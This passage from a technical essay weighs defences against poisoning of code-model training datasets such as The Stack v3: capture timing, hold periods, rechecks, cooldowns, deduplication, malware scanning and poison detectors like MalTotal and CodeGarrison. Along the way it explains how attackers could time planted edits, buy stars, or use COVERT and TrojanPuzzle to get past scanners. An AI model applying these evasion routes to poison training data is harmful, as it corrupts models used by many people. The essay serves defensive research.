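The formula also shows why the 89.5% doesn't apply to code. In a 90-day crawl, shuffling would protect almost completely against a change that a maintainer reverts within hours. If the change lasts 67 days, the median for malicious packages in the study described earlier, protection falls to 26%. If nobody reviews the code and it stays up for the whole crawl, shuffling provides no protection.

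Shuffling a list of repositories takes almost no effort. The crawls for The Stack are already hard to predict, so shuffling would add little protection unless a builder began crawling on a regular schedule. It also fails when an outsider can request a capture, as anyone can from Software Heritage.

### Waiting before release

With a hold period, the curator copies an article, sets the copy aside for longer than it usually takes to detect a bad edit, and then applies any corrections made in the meantime. On Wikipedia, editors undid about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimate that a one-day hold would reduce the remaining vandalism by a factor of five, from 50% to 10%.

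When the wait ends, the curator has to start from the old copy and accept only corrections to it. Taking the newest version would only move the capture time, and the attacker could make the edit just before the new capture. The corrections must come from trusted moderators, or an attacker could use false ones to remove good material.

The 90% figure depends on Wikipedia's volunteers, and most code repositories have no comparable reviewers. Holding a poisoned encryption library for a year doesn't make it less harmful if no one reads the code in that time. A hold period helps only if someone finds the problem, the correction or removal is visible at the source, and the dataset builder checks the source again.

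Even a long hold would catch only a minority of subtle flaws. Vulnerabilities in PyPI packages go undiscovered for a median of three years. If people found them at a steady rate, they would find about 19% within eleven months.

### The Stack v3's eleven months

Hugging Face had The Stack v3 for about eleven months, from August 2025 to July 2026, before releasing it. The gaps for earlier versions were shorter, at about four and five months. These gaps could have served as hold periods, though nobody seems to have planned them that way.

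Hugging Face reports that it applied opt-out requests before the release. Its documentation doesn't mention checking whether any repositories had been deleted or suspended since the crawl, so little planted code was probably removed in the eleven months between the crawl and the release.

Rechecking the repositories would have taken much less work than crawling them, because a recheck needs only each repository's web page, while the crawler also downloaded its files. At 32 pages a second, rechecking 224 million pages would take about 81 days. The builder could do this while filtering the data, and it would not delay the release if the filtering took longer than that.

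Most of the repositories that have disappeared will be harmless, so it is less clear what to do with them. A builder could drop only those that were very new when the crawler copied them, or scan them more closely.

This kind of recheck would also miss bad changes that maintainers had reverted, since the repositories would still be online. To find those changes, the builder would have to look for code that was added shortly before the capture and removed soon after. This requires the project's history, which the crawler didn't download.

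### How package managers wait

Package managers have recently added waiting periods of their own. Willison (2026) lists the releases:

| Tool | Language | Option added |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm and Yarn | JavaScript | September 2025 |
| Bun | JavaScript | October 2025 |
| Deno | JavaScript | December 2025 |
| uv | Python | December 2025 |
| pip | Python | January 2026 |
| npm | JavaScript | February 2026 |

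Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, couldn't think of another feature that competing package managers had adopted as quickly as cooldowns. At first, pip accepted only a fixed cutoff date, but since April 2026 users can also set a minimum package age in days. InfoQ (2026) describes a test in which Willison set this to four days, and pip correctly selected an older version of his own package over the one he had just published.

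Users have to turn the option on in most of these tools. One exception is pnpm, which has waited a day by default since version 11.0, according to mcollina's *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*.

The evidence that waiting works comes mostly from individual attacks. Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells security software, says that waiting a week, or even a day, would have stopped malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library, from spreading. A day would also have been enough for the hijacked litellm and telnyx releases. mcollina claims that people catch most malicious versions within hours, but gives no measured rate. The claim is plausible for popular packages but much less so for obscure ones.

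Package managers wait before downloading a new version, so the user never gets a bad one if the registry removes it during the wait. Dataset builders usually download without waiting, so a later removal at the source leaves their copy unchanged unless they go back and check.

Package users who wait also benefit from other people scanning new versions or installing them immediately, whereas hardly anyone runs the code in an obscure repository. But waiting has less of a downside for datasets. A month's wait makes little difference to a dataset that is already a year old at release, while a package user who waits a week may get an urgent security fix a week late, which is one reason some tools allow exceptions.

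A crawler could also wait until code has been public for at least 30 days before copying it. In the earlier example, it would skip the ten-day repository on day 4 and find it gone on day 34.

The waiting period has to apply to the current version of each file. Suppose an intruder changes a file on 1 March and the maintainer reverts the change on 3 March. A crawler that visits on 1 April and copies the project as it stood 30 days earlier will get the intruder's version. A crawler that copies only current files that haven't changed for 30 days will skip the file until 2 April and then copy the repaired version.

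### How old is the code really?

A minimum age is useful only if the builder can trust the dates, and anyone can put a false date on a Git commit. Hugging Face warns that the file times in The Stack v3 are only as accurate as GitHub's metadata.

Builders can get better dates from records that the repository's owner doesn't control:

- GitHub's creation date shows when the repository began, but its owner may have added the code years later.
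- GH Archive may have recorded the commit ID when somebody published the commit. A record from March shows that this exact version existed in March.
- A Software Heritage visit shows that the code was public on the date of the visit.

GH Archive and Software Heritage can show that code is at least a certain age, but neither has complete coverage. Many legitimate files would have no independent date, so a rule requiring one would exclude them.

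Builders can also create their own evidence by visiting each repository twice and keeping only files that are identical both times. Suppose the first visit comes at a random time in a crawl of *W* days and the second exactly *G* days later. For code that goes online when the crawl starts and stays up for *d* days, the chance of passing is

*P* = (*d* − *G*) / *W*

if *d* is greater than *G*, up to a maximum of 1, and zero otherwise. For a 90-day crawl, the results are:

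| Time public | One visit | Two visits, 30 days apart |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.8% | 0% |
| 30 days | 33% | 0% |
| 60 days | 67% | 33% |
| 90 days | 100% | 67% |
| 120 days | 100% | 100% |

Requiring code to be present at two visits excludes all code that is public for less than the gap between them, whatever the order of the crawl. But an owner can defeat this rule by leaving the code up for four months.

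The rule also reduces coverage somewhat, because it discards files that programmers happened to edit between the visits. A looser rule would keep the first copy if its commit was still in the branch's history at the second visit. This would keep the edited files and still catch deleted repositories and force-pushes, but it would miss ordinary reversions, which leave the bad commit in the history.

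Nobody seems to have tested either rule on a code dataset. Someone could try a crude version by keeping only the files in The Stack v3 that are also in version 2. Version 2 has 67.5 TB of code and version 3 has 113.7 TB, so this would keep at most about 59% of the newer dataset. It would also discard nearly all the code written in the two years between them, which is the main reason to use version 3. Requiring two visits from Software Heritage would have excluded most of its origins as of August 2024, because it had visited them at most once.

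Carlini and colleagues discuss a related defence for web data, which is to trust a picture and caption only if they appear on many different websites. They leave the details to future work and note that an attacker could respond by poisoning more sites. Counting the repositories that contain a file would be an especially weak defence on GitHub, where an attacker can open more accounts and upload the same file to each.

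### Keeping the best-known copy

Near-duplicate removal already protects against some planted code, although builders introduced it for other reasons. If an attacker copies a popular 1,000-token encryption file and changes one token to select ECB, at most five of the file's five-token runs change. The similarity between the two versions is about 0.99, far above the 0.7 threshold, so the builder keeps only one of them.

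The Stack favours copies with more stars and forks, so it would almost always keep the popular original over a new and obscure copy.

The filter doesn't affect a planted file that resembles nothing else in the dataset. It can also help an attacker. If an intruder alters the popular original, the builder will keep the altered version and discard clean copies from smaller projects. An attacker who buys enough stars for a planted copy could get the same result.

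It is better to recheck repositories before removing duplicates. If a builder keeps a planted copy because of its bought stars and later drops it because the repository has disappeared, the clean copies will already be gone. People who use the full version of The Stack v3 can avoid this loss, because it includes all the near-duplicates and marks which belong together. But they have to remove the duplicates themselves, or the planted copies will stay in.

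### Scanning for known malware

Lozhkov and colleagues scanned StarCoder2's training data for malware with ClamAV, an antivirus program, and removed 59,442 files (0.009%). They added signatures from another provider, except those with a high risk of false alarms. The scan covered source code, notebooks, issues and pull requests, but not documentation.

The extra signatures dated from 16 November 2023, ten weeks after the Software Heritage graph that supplied the code. The scan could therefore catch malware that nobody had recognised when the archive copied it. Delay helps here even if the original repository is gone, because the scanner works on the copy. A builder could rescan with new signatures before each release for little more than the cost of computing time.

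We can't tell from the 0.009% how much malware the scan missed, because the researchers report no manual check of the files that passed. Signatures can't catch malware that no one has reported, and they aren't meant to catch insecure code. Hugging Face lists no malware scan among the processing steps for version 3 and warns that the dataset may contain malicious code.

### Looking for malicious behaviour

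Newer detectors try to recognise what a program does. Zhao and colleagues' detector, MalTotal, first looks for operations that malware often uses, such as running system commands or sending data over a network. It then collects the code that leads to each operation and uses a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether the purpose is malicious. Using these excerpts instead of every source file cut the cost for 2,168 repositories from $86.25 to $5.19.

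The researchers tested MalTotal on samples they had labelled as malicious or harmless. Precision is the share of its alerts that were correct, and recall is the share of malicious samples it found.

| Language | Samples | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 6,444 | 95.7% | 96.9% |
| JavaScript | 9,545 | 93.3% | 88.9% |
| Java | 150 | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| PHP | 286 | 98.5% | 90.2% |
| Go | 160 | 95.9% | 87.5% |

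Some of these samples might have been in the language model's training data, so the researchers also tested it on 260 malicious packages published after its release. Recall for Python fell to 92.6%. For JavaScript, recall rose to 92.5% and precision fell to 89.2%. This suggests that detection still works on new malicious packages, though these may have used familiar methods.

MalTotal's precision was much lower on real repositories. It scanned 120,000 and flagged 1,553, of which 502 (32%) were false alarms. Many of these were legitimate tools for controlling or monitoring computers. False alarms made up more of the results because malicious repositories were a far smaller share of this collection than of the test samples. That share would presumably be even smaller in most datasets, since the researchers had chosen repositories with suspicious stars.

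For a dataset builder, though, a false alarm only means losing a harmless repository. The 502 false alarms were about 0.4% of the repositories scanned. At the same rate, a scan of The Stack v3 would wrongly flag roughly 940,000 of its 224 million repositories. The builder could discard them all without reviewing any, but the dataset would then have fewer examples of security and administration tools, which might matter to some users.

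Running the language model on the 120,000 repositories cost $338. At the same cost per repository, running it on The Stack v3 would cost about $630,000. Preparing the excerpts took about another 94 seconds per repository in the smaller cost test. For the whole dataset, that would be more than 600 years of processing, though a builder could divide it among many machines. Scanning only new or missing repositories would be much cheaper.

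MalTotal can miss attacks that cross between programming languages or hide in a program's dependencies. An attacker could also write comments to mislead the language model. MalTotal would probably also pass an ordinary-looking library that uses ECB.

### Looking for poison

A few detectors look for training poison directly. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) presents one called CodeGarrison. It converts each piece of code into lists of numbers that represent its structure and wording, and a neural network classifies the code as clean or poisoned.

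CodeGarrison was trained and tested on 250,000 Java samples, half of them clean and half altered by one of four attack methods. These methods rename parts of a program or add code that does nothing, in order to change a model's predictions. CodeGarrison classified between 90.3% and 95.5% of the samples correctly, depending on the method.

It did less well on one attack it hadn't seen. The researchers retrained it four times, leaving out a different method each time, and then tested it on the missing one:

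| Attack method | Accuracy when included in training | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---|
| DAMP | 93.1% | 92.5% |
| MHM | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| ALERT | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| CodeFooler | 90.3% | 60.9% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on these balanced tests, so 60.9% is poor. The paper's text also gives 68.6% for the same result, but only 60.9% fits the reported average of 85.6%. The researchers explain that CodeFooler's changes barely affect the numbers that CodeGarrison uses. The average is therefore a bad guide to how CodeGarrison would handle a new attack, which could resemble CodeFooler.

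The paper also gives conflicting accuracy figures for ONION, an older detector that looks for words that seem out of place. The figure is about 90% in one part and between 42% and 54% in another, so CodeGarrison may be only slightly better than ONION.

False alarms would be a bigger problem than with MalTotal. CodeGarrison wrongly flagged between 4% and 6% of clean samples, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. In a dataset of a billion files, 1,000 of them poisoned, CodeGarrison would catch about 930 of the poisoned files if they resembled its training examples, but it would also flag at least 40 million clean ones. A builder couldn't review that many files, and discarding them would lose much more coverage than the 0.4% lost with MalTotal.

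About 70 files would be left, fewer than the 100 documents that failed to poison the text models in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But one attacker's files may resemble each other, so the detector could easily miss most of them.

None of this tests the ECB attack, because the altered samples were meant to disguise what code does, not to teach a model an insecure habit. Ghannoum and Ghafari also describe two poisoning attacks designed to get past code scanners. COVERT puts the harmful code in explanatory text that the program never runs, while TrojanPuzzle leaves the suspicious parts out of the planted files. A scanner that looks for insecure function calls could miss both.

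### Comparing the defences

Rechecking sources and rescanning for malware seem the best value for a builder who already spends months preparing a dataset. A second visit protects better against short-lived code but costs more. The MalTotal and CodeGarrison costs in the table are extrapolations from small tests.

| Defence | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random capture order | Changes timed to a predictable visit | Code that stays up throughout the crawl | Almost nothing |
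| Hold period | Problems that people find and correct during the wait | Code that nobody reviews | Freshness, unless processing takes as long anyway |
| Rechecking sources | Repositories removed between capture and release | Reverted changes and code still online | About 81 days of page requests, and harmless code that has disappeared |
| Minimum public age | Code deleted or reverted within the minimum | Code left up for longer | A few weeks of freshness, and files without a reliable date |
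| Two matching snapshots | Code public for less than the gap between visits | Code left up for longer | A second crawl, and files edited between visits |
| Near-duplicate removal | Altered copies of better-known files | Original files, bought stars and changes to popular projects | Nothing extra, since builders already do it |
| Malware signatures | Malware that somebody has already reported | New malware and insecure code | Computing time, and 0.009% of files for StarCoder2 |
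| MalTotal | Much of the malware in five languages | Insecure code, and attacks that cross between languages | About $630,000 plus processing for The Stack v3, and 0.4% of repositories |
| CodeGarrison | Most Java samples altered by familiar methods | Some new methods, and probably the ECB attack | 4% to 6% of clean files |
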